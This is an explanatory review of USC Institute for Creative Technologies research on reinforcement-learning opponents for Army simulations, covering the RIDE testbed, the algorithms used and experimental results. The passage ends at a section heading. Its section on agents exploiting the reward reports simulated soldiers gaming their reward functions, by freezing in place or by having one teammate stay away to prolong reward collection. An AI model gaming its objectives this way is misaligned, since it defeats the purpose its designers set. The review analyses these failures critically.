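# Machine learning for simulated opponents at the USC Institute for Creative Technologies

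## Army simulations, reinforcement learning and the RIDE testbed

The United States Army trains soldiers and commanders partly in computer simulations of combat. These simulations need an enemy, and usually friendly units and civilians too. Staffing all of those roles with people is expensive, so computers control many of them. The military calls these computer-controlled units synthetic forces (also computer-generated or semi-automated forces), and most of them follow rules that people wrote in advance. Since about 2020, the Institute for Creative Technologies (ICT), an Army-sponsored research centre at the University of Southern California, has tried to build synthetic forces that learn how to fight from experience. Volkan Ustun, a research scientist, leads the work in the institute's Human-inspired Adaptive Teaming Systems (HATS) lab. Much of it takes place in the institute's own simulation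 testbed, the Rapid Integration and Development Environment (RIDE).

### Written rules and their costs

Ustun's lab usually cites the Army's One Semi-Automated Forces (OneSAF) as its example of the problem. OneSAF is a constructive simulation, in which simulated people operate simulated equipment while human staff give orders from outside. PEO STRI, the Army office that buys training simulators, described it in 2023 as a model of platforms, systems and Army doctrine at brigade level and below. The U.S. Army's 2013 handbook entry, *One Semi-Automated Force (OneSAF)*, describes modelled behaviours for units from the fire team, a group of about four soldiers, up to the company. *Reinforcement learning for autonomous and novel behavior in OneSAF*, by Kelly, Pevey and Roach, describes those behaviours as rule-based and customisable. The system is still in service. In November 2026, Halldale's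 *Game Engines Meet Army Simulation at I/ITSEC* reported on a plugin that connects it to the Unreal game engine.

A simulated fire team might follow a rule to halt, take cover and return fire if an enemy appears within 300 metres. That may work on open ground, but someone has to write another rule in case the enemy appears at an upstairs window or the only cover is a wooden fence. Ustun, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Synthetic Characters for Military Training*, argue that this approach would need rules for each task, each environment and every possible interaction. They call even the best results brittle, because a unit cannot adjust to situations the rule writers did not foresee. Kelly and colleagues add that complex situations call for more rules than people can work out. Both groups were building an alternative to hand-written rules, and they support their criticisms more with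 argument than with measurements.

The Army has reached a similar diagnosis by looking at staffing. DEVCOM Soldier Center's *Training and Simulation Portfolio Overview* (2026), a slide deck from the Army's simulation research centre in Orlando, lists two problems: programmers keep re-implementing existing behaviours in each new simulation, which adds cost, and large exercises need many human operators, or "pucksters", to manage the simulated forces. The centre's research goal is fully autonomous forces on both sides. It plans to transfer the results to the Next Generation Constructive, a simulation for training the staffs of divisions and larger formations. The Army awarded a three-year, $40 million contract for that simulation's engine in July 2025, according to CPE ST3's *PEO STRI Awards Contract for Army's Next Generation Constructive Core Simulation Software* (2025). ICT's early learning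 experiments are far smaller in scale, involving only a handful of soldiers.

### The institute and the HATS lab

In August 1999, the Army gave USC a five-year, $45 million contract to establish ICT. Nextgov's *Army turns to Hollywood for realism* (2000) covered the institute's opening and the plan to bring the film industry's skills to military simulators. A second five-year award, of $100 million, followed (Los Angeles Times, *Record Research Grant for USC*). ICT is a University Affiliated Research Center, a university laboratory with long-term ties to a Defense Department sponsor, and still had that status in October 2026 (Bathurst, 2026, *AI Platform Earns VA Approval to Support Veterans*). The department expects such centres to be objective and free of conflicts of interest. *Rapid Prototyping for Simulation and Training with the Rapid Integration & Development* (Hartholt, McCullough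 and colleagues, 2021) therefore presents ICT as a neutral adviser on what the Army should require and buy. However, the Army pays for the research, and ICT's own staff wrote most of the published evidence on its learning agents.

Ustun trained as an industrial engineer and joined the institute in 2012. Sources give him different titles, mainly because his title changed. Hartholt and colleagues listed him in 2021 as Associate Director of the Cognitive Architecture Group. Ustun signed *Training Synthetic AI Agents to Work (Well) With Humans* (2025) as Director of the HATS Lab, and in 2026 the lab's website listed him as Research Lead and Principal Investigator.

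As the older group's name suggests, the work began with cognitive architectures. A cognitive architecture is a hypothesis about the fixed machinery of a mind, which should be able to think once knowledge and skills are added. Ustun helped develop one called Sigma, which is meant to run symbolic rules, probabilities and neural networks on a single mechanism, the factor graph (a network that breaks a large calculation into small linked ones). In 2021, Ustun and colleagues planned to combine Sigma with RIDE and Shiva, a library of learning algorithms. Shiva would discover behaviour by trial and error, and Sigma would supply prior knowledge, such as doctrine or a commander's guidance.

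Learning soon became the lab's main approach. The HATS Lab publication list has a new version of Sigma in 2021, reinforcement learning papers from 2022 to 2024, and then work with language models, including AI-assisted writing of training scenarios. Ustun attributes the change to the lab's growing interest in learning from experience. The need that Sigma was meant to meet remained. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Dynamic Adaptive Synthetic Characters*, a project sheet that dates the work on learning characters from 2019, still lists tactics and military hierarchies as knowledge the researchers are trying to build in. The lab has also widened its aims to include software that proposes courses of action to commanders, according to the institute's *Human-inspired Adaptive Teaming Systems (HATS)* page.

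### How a simulated soldier learns

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. In a simple example, two soldiers are on a street with a low wall halfway along it. Red, the learner, defends the far end, while Blue follows a script and walks up the street towards Red.

At every time step Red receives an *observation*, the information the designers let it sense. For agents that learned to take cover in RIDE, Hartholt and colleagues used rays that spread out from the soldier and returned the distance each travelled and whether it hit terrain or the enemy. They also supplied the enemy's coordinates, which a real soldier would often lack. Red then picks an *action* from a short list: step in one of four directions, turn, or fire. The simulator advances one step and returns a *reward*, a number computed by the designers' reward function.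 Red might get +1 for hitting Blue, −1 for being hit, and −0.001 for every step to discourage delay.

Red's *policy* is the rule that maps observations to actions, in this work a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, written E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. If crouching behind the wall tends to end in +1 rather than −1, training raises the probability that Red goes there, without any explicit instruction to use the wall.

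Kelly and colleagues tried reinforcement learning in OneSAF, with a reward that added up speed, distance to the destination, the agent's health, the enemy's health and a penalty for leaving the area. Their agent moved well, since it got feedback on movement at every step. It seldom fired promptly, because encounters were rare and the reward for a shot came only after a delay, and they judged the existing rule-based firing better. Replacing rules with reinforcement learning moves much of the designer's judgement into the reward function, where mistakes can be harder to spot.

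*Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), a method that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, is the one ICT used for its first cover-taking agents. It works in rounds. Red plays a batch of fights with its current policy and stores what happened. A second network, the critic, estimates how much total reward usually follows from each observation. If an action led to more than the estimate, its *advantage* A is positive and the update makes that action likelier; if it led to less, the update makes it rarer. The "proximal" part is a limit on the size of the change. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by the old one. PPO maximises the average of

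min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where "clip" holds r between the two bounds and ε is commonly 0.2. Suppose Red went to the wall 20 per cent of the time and it paid off. Raising that to 24 per cent improves the score; going further in the same round gains nothing. The caution has a reason. The batch came from the old policy, and a big jump would carry Red into situations the batch does not cover. After the update Red throws the batch away and plays a new one.

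If Blue also learns, the problem becomes *multi-agent reinforcement learning* (MARL). Red has discovered the wall, and Blue, after losing a few hundred fights, discovers the alley that leads behind it. Red sees the same street and takes the same action as before, but now gets shot. From Red's position the world has changed, although only Blue's policy is different. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. Red's stored experience goes out of date, and the two learners can keep adapting to each other without either improving. Teammates cause the same problem, because a soldier who relies on a partner's covering fire has to learn again when the partner's behavior changes.

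One remedy is a *centralised critic*. In MADDPG, the method Ustun and colleagues used for their first team fights, each soldier has its own critic, which receives the full state of the simulation and everyone's actions during training and guides the soldier "like a coach". An ordinary critic estimates Q(red's observation, red's action), while a centralised one estimates Q(full state, red's action, blue's action). Because both actions are inputs, the immediate result of a step no longer depends on how Blue chose its move, and the critic can account for the alley instead of treating its effect as bad luck. This reduces the instability but doesn't eliminate it, because Blue's later behaviour still changes and the critic's long-run estimates must keep up. After training, the critics are removed and each soldier acts only on its own observations, without the extra information the critics had.

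### Two meanings of "adaptive"

A trained policy is normally a file of fixed numbers. It responds to what a trainee does during an exercise but doesn't learn from it. A squad that beats the policy by going around to the left can try the same route against the same policy the next day. The agents that Ustun and colleagues trained are adaptive in the sense that experience shaped their behavior before any exercise began.

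Other writers use the word for something that changes while soldiers train. *REALITY CHECK* (Marino, 2025), an article in an Army magazine, quotes officials who expect future weapon trainers to adjust a scenario's difficulty to the soldier's performance. A system could do this without a learning opponent, for example by following a written rule that adds two enemies after an easy win. An opponent that relearned during an exercise would be short of data, because learning from scratch can take tens of thousands of fights and a squad supplies only a few in an afternoon.

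Ustun and colleagues want characters that are aware of trainees and their needs. Such characters would be closer to the second meaning than the agents they have built. As a middle course, they suggest that tournaments among many learning agents might produce finished opponents at different levels of difficulty. An instructor could then choose among them without any agent learning during the exercise.

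### RIDE

Ordinary military simulators suit this research poorly because learning takes so many fights. In the lab's first team experiment, the learning side needed about 60,000 fights before it won consistently. At one minute each, run one after another in real time, those fights would take almost six weeks, and a researcher who then changed the reward function would have to start again. Ustun and colleagues therefore call for a simulator that runs much faster than real time and can send data to learning software during the simulation. They found most existing simulators inadequate, and the institute developed RIDE to meet this need.

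Arno Hartholt and Ed Fast have led RIDE since 2019, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *RIDE* project page. Signal Magazine reported that the institute built it for internal use and that it later spread to other parts of the Defense Department and to industry. The Office of Naval Research funded it, along with the Army's Cross Functional Teams, which steer the service's modernisation projects. The Army was interested in RIDE for its Synthetic Training Environment, a programme it began in 2017 to merge live exercises, virtual reality, constructive simulation and games into one system. The Army had wanted a complete version of that system by 2023, but Marino found only some features in use in July 2025. RIDE is mainly for developers, who use it to try out ideas for the programme, so an agent that runs in RIDE has not necessarily been used in a training exercise.

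Hartholt and colleagues divide the software into three layers. The bottom layer is a commercial game engine, mainly Unity, that supplies graphics, physics, sound and pathfinding. Key functions are also available for Unreal. The middle layer adds what a military simulation needs, such as terrain, combat, scenarios, behaviours and links to machine learning tools. Individual projects form the top layer, and parts that prove useful are moved into the middle layer for everyone to use. Components of the same type share a common interface, so a researcher can replace a scripted squad with a learned one without changing the rest of the scenario.

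The simulated terrain comes from One World Terrain, the Army's programme for three-dimensional models of real places. The programme is still active; GovCon Wire reported a $217 million contract for the company Vantor in February 2026. ICT's automated process turns drone photographs or Microsoft Bing imagery into terrain that a simulation can load. The places modelled include the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California, where Army units hold live exercises. A further step labels materials so that a simulated soldier can distinguish a concrete block, which is good cover, from a wooden fence, which only blocks the view. The simulation can also use the labels to slow movement over dirt that rain has turned to mud.

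RIDE calculates line of sight from the objects between two soldiers, and it includes weapon and health systems along with Army-validated physical models. These make hits and misses more credible, but a learned squad may still not move as a real enemy would. Scripted units can use state machines, which switch them between modes such as patrol and attack, or behaviour trees, which choose the next action by checking a branching list of conditions. Learned units use ML-Agents, Unity's toolkit for passing observations, actions and rewards between a game scene and a learning algorithm. People can control soldiers in the same scene over a network, and researchers can record their play as training data.

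RIDE has many uses besides simulating opponents. More than 30 organisations had used it by 2021, and the institute has since issued licences to over fifty, including West Point, Lockheed Martin and the Army Research Laboratory. The laboratory used RIDE's terrain in a project on displaying battlefield data to teams. ICT staff have built a guided tour of a mock Iraqi city at Fort Irwin, a campus scavenger hunt, and a wargame of the 1943 invasion of Sicily for comparing AI-generated plans with the historical ones. Other projects add conversational characters or generate English summaries of a simulated battle for review afterwards. Hartholt, Fast and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Demonstrating the Rapid Integration & Development Environment (RIDE)* that quality varies across such a broad system.

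The institute recently stopped issuing RIDE as one large quarterly release and now distributes it in separate packages, according to its undated notice *Transition to Package-Based Distribution*. Core packages are public on GitHub. Specialised ones require a signed agreement, and the first of these simulates a platoon of drones and four-legged robots. The software that loads real-world terrain is also restricted, so outsiders may need the institute's permission to repeat an experiment that uses such terrain. But the HATS lab publishes its own sample environments and learning code, which anyone can run.

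## Learning agents tested on fixed tasks and against scripted opponents

Between 2020 and 2024 the lab's experiments grew from one simulated soldier hiding behind a block to a small team holding off an advancing enemy. In the experiments described here, the enemy stood still or followed a script. This makes the results easier to interpret, because any improvement comes from the learning agents, but a policy that beats a fixed opponent may be of little use against others.

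### Taking cover

In a small first trial, Ustun and colleagues trained nine agents at once in nine randomly generated layouts for 15 minutes, or 500,000 simulation steps. An agent earned 5 points for reaching the right cover area and lost 1/5000 of a point for every action. After training, it usually reached cover in under 15 seconds. The researchers then compared it, on a new layout, with a scripted agent that knew the whole layout and calculated the nearest point of full cover. The trained agent found the best position from its own observations. Every object carried the label "enemy", "cover" or "wall", which made the task easier.

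*Learning to Take Cover on Geo-Specific Terrains via Reinforcement Learning* (Aris, Ustun and Kumar, 2022) removed the "cover" label and moved the task to drone-captured models of the USC campus and Catalina Island. The agent and a stationary opponent started in a small square of terrain, and the agent had 5,000 steps to get out of sight. The simulator sampled points on the agent's body and counted the agent as covered if more than 88 per cent of those points were hidden from the opponent. Getting far enough away also counted, because a shot from that distance would be impractical, but hiding behind something was almost always faster. The agent learned with PPO, using ray casts and the opponent's relative position as inputs.

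A successful agent received 5 + 5X, where X was the fraction of time left, minus 1/5000 for each step taken. If it finished at step 1,000, X was 0.8, so it earned 9 − 0.2 = 8.8. Finishing at the last moment earned 4, and failing earned −1. The formula therefore rewarded speed, but hiding late still earned much more than never hiding. Aris and colleagues found that changing the reward structure made little difference here, though it did matter in their later work with teams.

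They trained on up to 192 areas of the campus and 152 of Catalina, and kept another 34 campus areas and 15 Catalina areas for testing. Success on unseen campus areas improved as the number of training areas grew to about 16, then levelled off. A follow-up suggested that the choice of areas matters too. The median number of steps averaged 1,470 across four models trained on one set of 16 areas, and 3,140 across four models trained on a different set of 16.

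The results on unseen areas were as follows, with success rates first and median finishing times, in steps, in brackets.

| Player | Campus | Catalina |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on campus | 83% (932) | 80% (2,294) |
| Agent trained on Catalina | 72% (1,481) | 91% (819) |
| Agent trained on campus, then Catalina | 71% (1,093) | 99% (648) |
| Agent trained on Catalina, then campus | 82% (895) | 56% (3,396) |
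| Human seeing only the rays | 97% (715) | 100% (536) |
| Human seeing the normal picture | 100% (389) | 100% (510) |

Aris and colleagues concluded that the agents reached human-level performance on the terrain they had trained on when the human had only the information available to the agents. This is nearly right on Catalina for the agent trained on both terrains. It overstates performance on the campus, where the agent trained there failed about one attempt in six and the human failed about one in thirty. On the campus areas it had trained on, that agent had a faster median than the human (1,092 steps against 1,455) but still failed more often. The comparison included only one person, so it can't show how soldiers in general would do.

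Training on one terrain sped up learning on the other in only one direction. An agent trained first on the campus reached its peak on Catalina after about 2.2 million steps, against 4.3 million for one starting from scratch. An agent trained first on Catalina took longer on the campus, 6.8 million steps instead of 5.8 million. The researchers suggest that pre-training helps only when the new terrain is no harder than the old one. That fits the results, but two terrains are too few to test it. The agents also lost some of their earlier skill when retrained. The agent retrained on Catalina fell from 83 to 71 per cent on unseen campus areas.

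### Clearing a room

For their first team experiment, Ustun and colleagues used Shiva, their library of learning algorithms. A researcher can run the same algorithm in Unity, a grid-based game or simulated soccer without rebuilding the software around it. Shiva also supports imitation learning, in which an agent first copies an expert's recorded actions and then improves on them by trial and error. To make policies more robust, Shiva can add noise to an agent's observations or simulate the complete failure of a sensor.

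The algorithm they ran in Shiva was MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), which Ryan Lowe and colleagues introduced in 2017. Its centralised critics, which see every soldier's actions during training, learn from a store of past fights called a replay buffer. For each stored step, the critic of soldier *i* moves its estimate towards

yᵢ = rᵢ + γ · Q′ᵢ(next state, everyone's next actions),

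where rᵢ is the soldier's reward, γ is the discount on later rewards and Q′ᵢ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. Suppose a shot earns 1 point, the copy values the situation that follows at 4, and γ is 0.95. The target is then 1 + 3.8 = 4.8, and a critic that had estimated 3 raises its estimate. The soldier's policy, in turn, shifts towards actions that its critic values more highly.

MADDPG can also learn from old fights, which PPO discards. Storing every soldier's actions makes that less risky when teammates have since changed tactics.

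In the room-clearing scenario, three scripted blue soldiers entered a room one at a time and took up set positions. Two red soldiers had to stop them, and earned rewards for eliminating opponents and for teammates who survived. The room had two barricaded positions from which the red soldiers could fire without taking damage, but nobody told them about these positions. After 60,000 episodes (complete fights), the red team won consistently, and after 75,000 it won without losing anyone. The best policy used the barricades, as the researchers had expected.

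The experiment was a good check on the algorithm, because the researchers knew the answer and MADDPG found it without instructions, with two soldiers learning at once. It was a weak test of tactics, because Blue entered the same room in the same way in every fight. Red could have learned where to stand and when to fire in that room without learning how to defend rooms in general. To find out which it had learned, the researchers would have had to move the barricades or change how Blue entered.

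### Maps as graphs

RIDE was still slow for this kind of research, which often takes many training runs to find settings that work. *Graph Neural Network Based Behavior Prediction to Support Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Gurney and colleagues, 2021) replaced the three-dimensional scene with a graph of 27 linked waypoints, covering three buildings in an area of about 30 by 50 metres. Experiments ran seven times faster on average.

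A single blue soldier walked a scripted 34-step patrol around the buildings. Red soldiers gained 3 points for each hit on Blue and lost 4 each time Blue hit them. They also received a bonus at the end based on their remaining health. Every shot at a visible enemy within 25 metres hit. In many of the successful policies, Red found one strategic waypoint and barely left it. That's a sensible way to ambush a patrol that always takes the same route, but the researchers wanted this first red soldier to stand in for a human trainee, so they chose policies in which it moved more.

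They then tried to predict that soldier's next move with a graph neural network, which combines information about each waypoint with information about its neighbours. The network was right 89.3 per cent of the time. A second red soldier, learning to cooperate with the first, received the predictions as part of its observations. When the two started on the same side of the map, the second soldier reached a reward of 15 after 138,000 episodes. It took 186,500 episodes when it knew only its teammate's current position, and it never reached 15 without any information about its teammate. When they started on opposite sides, most of the speed-up came from knowing the teammate's position. Reaching a reward of 20 took 103,700 episodes without any information about the teammate, 85,100 with its position and 82,500 with the predictions.

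The study supports the narrow claim that a learner can benefit from knowing what its partner is about to do. The 89.3 per cent figure is little evidence of how well the network would predict people, because the "human" was a fixed policy that always made the same choice in the same situation, and the network learned from 280 steps of its behaviour. The network's inputs also included Blue's next three positions, which are available in advance only when Blue follows a script. Liu and colleagues had no human data and planned to collect some once pandemic restrictions eased.

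Chadalapaka, Ustun and Liu (2023), in *Leveraging Graph Networks to Model Environments in Reinforcement Learning*, moved the graph network into the policy so that an agent could use the structure of the map when choosing its actions. They compared different graph networks and different ways of combining the information from all the waypoints into one summary. Their stated goal was the best possible "sparring partner" for human trainees, and they reported that graph networks produced better-performing ones. However, they measured performance in a proof-of-concept environment designed to resemble an exercise with trainees, and a partner that scores well there could still be too strong or too strange to teach trainees much.

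### The scout mission and the commander

The lab's most ambitious scenario of this period is set at Razish, a training village at Fort Irwin. In Ustun and colleagues' 2020 plan, eleven blue soldiers approach from the south to occupy two hills overlooking the village. A three-person machine-gun team takes up a supporting position while two fire teams of four advance by bounding overwatch, in which one team moves while the other covers it. Four red soldiers, in two pairs, wait on or near the hills. Blue has no aerial reconnaissance and doesn't know where Red is.

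Blue also doesn't know what Red wants. Red might try to destroy the blue force with few losses of its own, delay it until reinforcements arrive, or steer it into a particular area. Each objective needs a different reward function and should lead to a different plan. The researchers worked with military experts to script Blue's behaviour according to doctrine. They thought the learned red team could also expose a weakness in that script if it kept finding a way through.

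The lab presented a version with learned opponents at a military simulation conference in 2022. In a later summary, Ustun wrote that the approach could scale up and greatly reduce the need for people to play the enemy. He gave no win rates or other results, so the claim is best read as a statement of the lab's hopes.

In *Leveraging Organizational Hierarchy to Simplify Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Ustun and Kumar (2024) rebuilt the scenario as a turn-based game on 116 waypoints and gave Red the task of delaying Blue. With a single level of agents, each red soldier's reward has to combine the team's goal with everything the soldier must do to achieve it, such as moving to a good position and avoiding damage. If these goals are weighted wrongly, a soldier may protect itself and let Blue through.

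Their alternative copies a chain of command. A commander agent assigns each soldier a target waypoint based on where the soldiers are in relation to the enemy. It earns reward for delaying Blue, so it learns which places are worth holding. The soldiers all use the same policy network and earn reward for reaching their targets quickly while dealing with any opponents they meet.

With its best settings, the two-level team earned 89.27 per cent of the maximum possible delaying reward, averaged over 20 training runs that differed only in their random starting values. The best team without a commander earned 76.37 per cent. Adding the commander closed more than half of the gap to the maximum, and the team learned faster. Twenty runs are much better evidence than a single successful one. Liu and colleagues think the commander helps by narrowing down the places each soldier has to explore, which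 is plausible given that there are 116 waypoints.

The opponent was still simple. Blue's soldiers headed for assigned waypoints and slowed to a quarter of their normal speed whenever they met a threat. A stretch that normally took 20 turns would take 80 under constant threat, so Red could cause a long delay just by appearing in the right places. A human squad might rush the position or go around it. The experiment shows that a commander helps a team learn this task, but not how long the same team would delay human opponents.

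### When agents exploit the reward

The chain of command was partly a response to how hard it is to write a good reward function. In the 2021 patrol experiment, Liu and colleagues found that a large bonus for finishing in good health made learning unstable, while a small one encouraged Red to attack recklessly. The failures were more obvious in the lab's work on ambushes.

In *Training Reinforcement Learning Agents to React to an Ambush for Military Simulations*, Aris, Ustun and Kumar (2024) began with three agents that had to reach a goal while staying hidden from a stationary enemy. They rewarded the agents for getting closer and penalised them for being visible. The agents became "catatonic", in the researchers' word. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, so it is often seen and loses points long before it learns that reaching the goal is rewarded. Standing still is the easiest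 way to stop losing points. The researchers replaced the penalty with a reward for being hidden, but still had to balance it carefully against the reward for approaching the goal. Letting the enemy shoot worked better, because a dead agent could not collect the goal reward, and this was enough incentive to stay hidden.

In another failure, which looked like teamwork, two agents walked to the goal and stayed there while the third walked off in the opposite direction. The episode ended when all three were near the goal, and the researchers had added a reward for standing on it so that early arrivals would wait for the others. Suppose, for illustration, that each waiting agent earns 0.01 points per step, an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and the team gets 5 points when everyone arrives. If all three arrive at step 200, they get the 5 points and the episode ends. If the third stays away,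 the other two can wait from step 200 until the end and earn 2 × 800 × 0.01 = 16 points. The agents had found a strategy that earned more reward but defeated the purpose of the exercise.

The fix was to make the reward for finishing always larger than anything the team could earn by waiting. In the example, it had to exceed 20 points, the most two agents could collect in a full episode. This closes one loophole, but a designer who later lengthened the episode or raised the waiting reward would have to recalculate the finishing reward. The researchers noticed the problem because an agent walking away from its goal is easy to see, but a flaw that made an opponent slightly too cautious could go unnoticed for much longer.

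The remaining tests were simpler. In one, agents on a flat strip received an on-off signal to either charge through enemy fire or flee, and a single policy learned to do both. Aris and colleagues hope that a commander agent will eventually send such signals. In the ambush test, agents crossed a flat plane and an enemy appeared when they reached the middle. The agents had to stop to shoot accurately. They learned to stop, kill the enemy and continue, though they sometimes looped back towards the start. The researchers left varying the time and place of the ambush to future work, so it is hard to tell whether the agents are reacting to an ambush or have learned to expect one halfway across.

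A reward function with fixed weights produces a policy with one fixed set of priorities, and changing those priorities means training again. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from the lab, studies policies that receive the weights as an input. During training the weights change from one run to the next, so that a user can later choose a new trade-off without retraining. The researchers mention game and training characters that must balance dealing damage against avoiding it. An instructor could, in principle, make such an opponent bolder or more cautious between exercises.

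The benchmark's agents distribute a city's resources, such as water and labour, among competing demands. It involves no combat, but some of the difficulties would probably carry over. When an objective gave no reward until production passed a threshold, agents tended to produce too little, so they used up resources and got nothing for it. A red soldier would make the same mistake by leaving a blocking position just before the delay starts to count.

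On three large problems with 100 resources and 100 demands, a graph-based policy found a much better range of solutions than an ordinary neural network did, but it was worse at following the user's priorities. Jiang and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0 to 1, based on whether giving an objective more weight produced more of it. The graph-based policy scored lower on all three problems, with 0.54 against the ordinary network's 0.82 on one of them. An opponent built this way might not become more cautious when an instructor asked it to.

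## Matches between learned teams and comparisons with human play

When both sides learn, neither can win by memorising a fixed script, but training takes more computation. The lab therefore looked for a way to move soldiers around realistic terrain with less computation before staging such matches there.

### Moving by waypoint

The lab's patrol and delaying experiments had replaced the three-dimensional scene with small graphs of 27 and 116 waypoints. The newer method, described in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Experiments in Unity through Waypoint Utilization* (Koresh, Ustun and colleagues, 2024), keeps the scene and automatically covers it with a much denser grid. The software starts from Unity's navigation mesh, a map of the surfaces a character can walk on, which excludes steep slopes. It places a first waypoint in the south-west corner, tries to create neighbours at a set distance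 in every direction, and links them. It rejects any waypoint with no walkable ground. It also rejects a link if no good path connects the two ends, if one end is much higher than the other, or if the walk is far longer than the straight-line distance, as it would be around a long wall.

At each decision, the agent can move to one of the eight neighbouring waypoints or stay put. The software blocks any choice that would use an invalid link, so the agent doesn't spend training time learning to avoid walls. A free-moving agent has to repeatedly set its rotation and its movement along two axes.

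Suppose, for example, that a good firing position is 40 metres away. An agent could reach it in 40 waypoint moves of one metre or 400 free movements of 10 centimetres. After *n* random steps, an untrained agent is typically about √*n* step lengths from where it started, so it would need roughly 40² = 1,600 waypoint moves to get that far, but 400² = 160,000 free movements. Discounting also shrinks a reward with each decision that comes before it. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 40 decisions away keeps 67 per cent of its value, and one 400 decisions away keeps less than 2 per cent.

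Aris, Ustun and Kumar first tried waypoints with a single agent looking for cover, in *Learning to Take Cover with Navigation-Based Waypoints via Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Koresh, who worked with all three on the next study, cites that work as a sign that waypoints can raise an agent's success rate and make its policy more general. Team combat was a harder test, partly because soldiers die before the fight ends.

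### Credit for soldiers who die

Suppose a red soldier breaks cover to draw fire and dies, and the distraction lets the rest of the team win. The soldier's record ends before the win, so ordinary training would only make soldiers less likely to break cover. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Teng and colleagues, 2021) calls this the posthumous credit assignment problem. The usual solution was to keep dead agents in the data, with a placeholder instead of an observation, until the whole team finished. Later rewards could then be credited to their actions, but the critic had to learn what the placeholders meant, and storing and processing them took memory and computation.

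Cohen's team at Unity designed an algorithm called MA-POCA (multi-agent posthumous credit assignment) that leaves dead agents out. Its critic uses attention, a neural network mechanism that can process a list of any length, so it can evaluate a team of four at one step and a team of three at the next. It estimates the future reward of the whole team, which means that a good position after a soldier's death still raises the estimated value of what the soldier did just before it. The advantage of soldier *j*'s action is

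Aⱼ = y − bⱼ,

where y is the estimated total reward for the team from that point on. The baseline bⱼ is what the team could expect given everyone's observations and the other soldiers' actions, but without knowing what *j* did. If y is 0.9 after the soldier breaks cover and bⱼ is 0.5, the advantage is +0.4, and training makes the sacrifice more likely.

Cohen and colleagues tested this in a game in which one agent had to die killing a dragon so that the others could pick up a key and escape. Agents trained with PPO escaped only about half the time, when one of them ran into the dragon by accident, and they gradually learned to avoid it. Agents trained with MA-POCA learned to make the sacrifice, and learned it much faster than those trained with COMA, an older team algorithm that used placeholders. The researchers averaged ten training runs per method. No suitable tasks with dying agents existed,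 so they built their own, which tested exactly the problem that MA-POCA was meant to solve.

### Self-play and Elo scores

The lab combined MA-POCA with self-play, in which agents train against current or earlier versions of themselves. The opposition improves along with the learner, and nobody has to write a script for it. But there is no fixed opponent to measure progress against, so researchers often use Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

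1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64 per cent of matches and a lead of 200 points to 76 per cent.

Elo ratings are comparable only between players who share a pool of opponents. If two chess clubs never play each other and both start beginners at 1,200 points, a member rated 1,800 in one could easily lose to a member rated 1,600 in the other. Separate self-play runs have the same problem, because each run rates its agents against their own earlier versions. A steep rise could mean that the final agents are very good or that the early ones were very bad. Koresh and colleagues compared Elo curves for waypoint and free movement and found that the waypoint curves rose faster and higher. They acknowledge that the comparison "may be slightly biased", but this understates the problem, because the two sets of agents had no opponents in common. They rightly made the two sets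 play each other as well.

For those matches, the researchers adapted a dodgeball game that comes with Unity's learning toolkit, adding hills, obstacles and unlimited ammunition. Each side had two short-range and two long-range soldiers, and two hits eliminated a soldier. Aiming was mostly automatic so that the agents could focus on positioning. The researchers trained teams for 20 million steps in each of four arenas, then let the waypoint teams leave the grid and change direction at any time, which they had not done in training. The waypoint teams still won more of the 100 matches in every arena. Although both types of soldier were trained with the same reward function, the long-range ones tended to hang back while the short-range ones attacked.

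The teams may have gained different amounts of experience from the same number of training steps. If a soldier moves further with one waypoint decision than with one free-movement decision, 20 million waypoint decisions contain a larger number of complete fights. That is an advantage when computing power is limited, but it leaves open whether free-moving teams would catch up with longer training.

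### The Razish matches

In *Abstracting Geo-specific Terrains to Scale Up Reinforcement Learning*, Ustun, Hans and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a copy of a real place, part of Razish, where the lab had set its scout mission. They first presented the work in 2024. The grid had 1,812 waypoints in an area of about 91 by 41 units. Four blue soldiers attacked four red defenders. Blue won if any of its soldiers reached a target near Red's starting area, while Red had to protect the target and eliminate the attackers. A soldier could survive five hits. The simulator aimed for both sides, with some random error so that distant shots missed more often.

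The researchers trained both sides with MA-POCA and self-play, once with waypoints and once with free movement, which produced four teams. Each pairing played 100 matches, one for every combination of ten blue and ten red starting positions.

| Blue (attacking) | Red (defending) | Result of 100 matches |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | Waypoints | Blue won 70 |
| Free movement | Free movement | Blue won 55 |
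| Waypoints | Free movement | Blue won 98 |
| Free movement | Waypoints | Red won 88 |

Against the same free-moving red team, Blue won 55 of 100 matches with free movement and 98 with waypoints. Against the same free-moving blue team, Red won at most 45 with free movement and 88 with waypoints. The team using waypoints therefore had the advantage, whether it was Blue or Red. This makes the matches much better evidence than the lab's Elo curves, which again came from separate runs. Chance could shift a score out of 100 by about ten either way, so Blue's 55 wins are compatible with an even contest, but the scores of 98 and 88 are not.

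Ustun and colleagues attribute Blue's general advantage to a diamond-shaped building that it could reach quickly and use as cover. They watched the matches and report that waypoint teams coordinated their movements better, kept formation and picked off opponents one at a time. This explanation is plausible but hard to distinguish from simpler ones, such as that the free-moving teams needed more training to reach the same standard.

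The results also depend on one trained team of each kind, whereas the lab's commander experiment averaged 20 training runs. A lucky run could explain part of the gap, though luck is unlikely to explain all of it, given Koresh's four arenas. Razish is a single small terrain, and every team in the matches was learned. Beating a free-moving team doesn't show that the waypoint team could beat a squad of people or a good script, which is what the Army uses now.

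### Human paths in Counter-Strike

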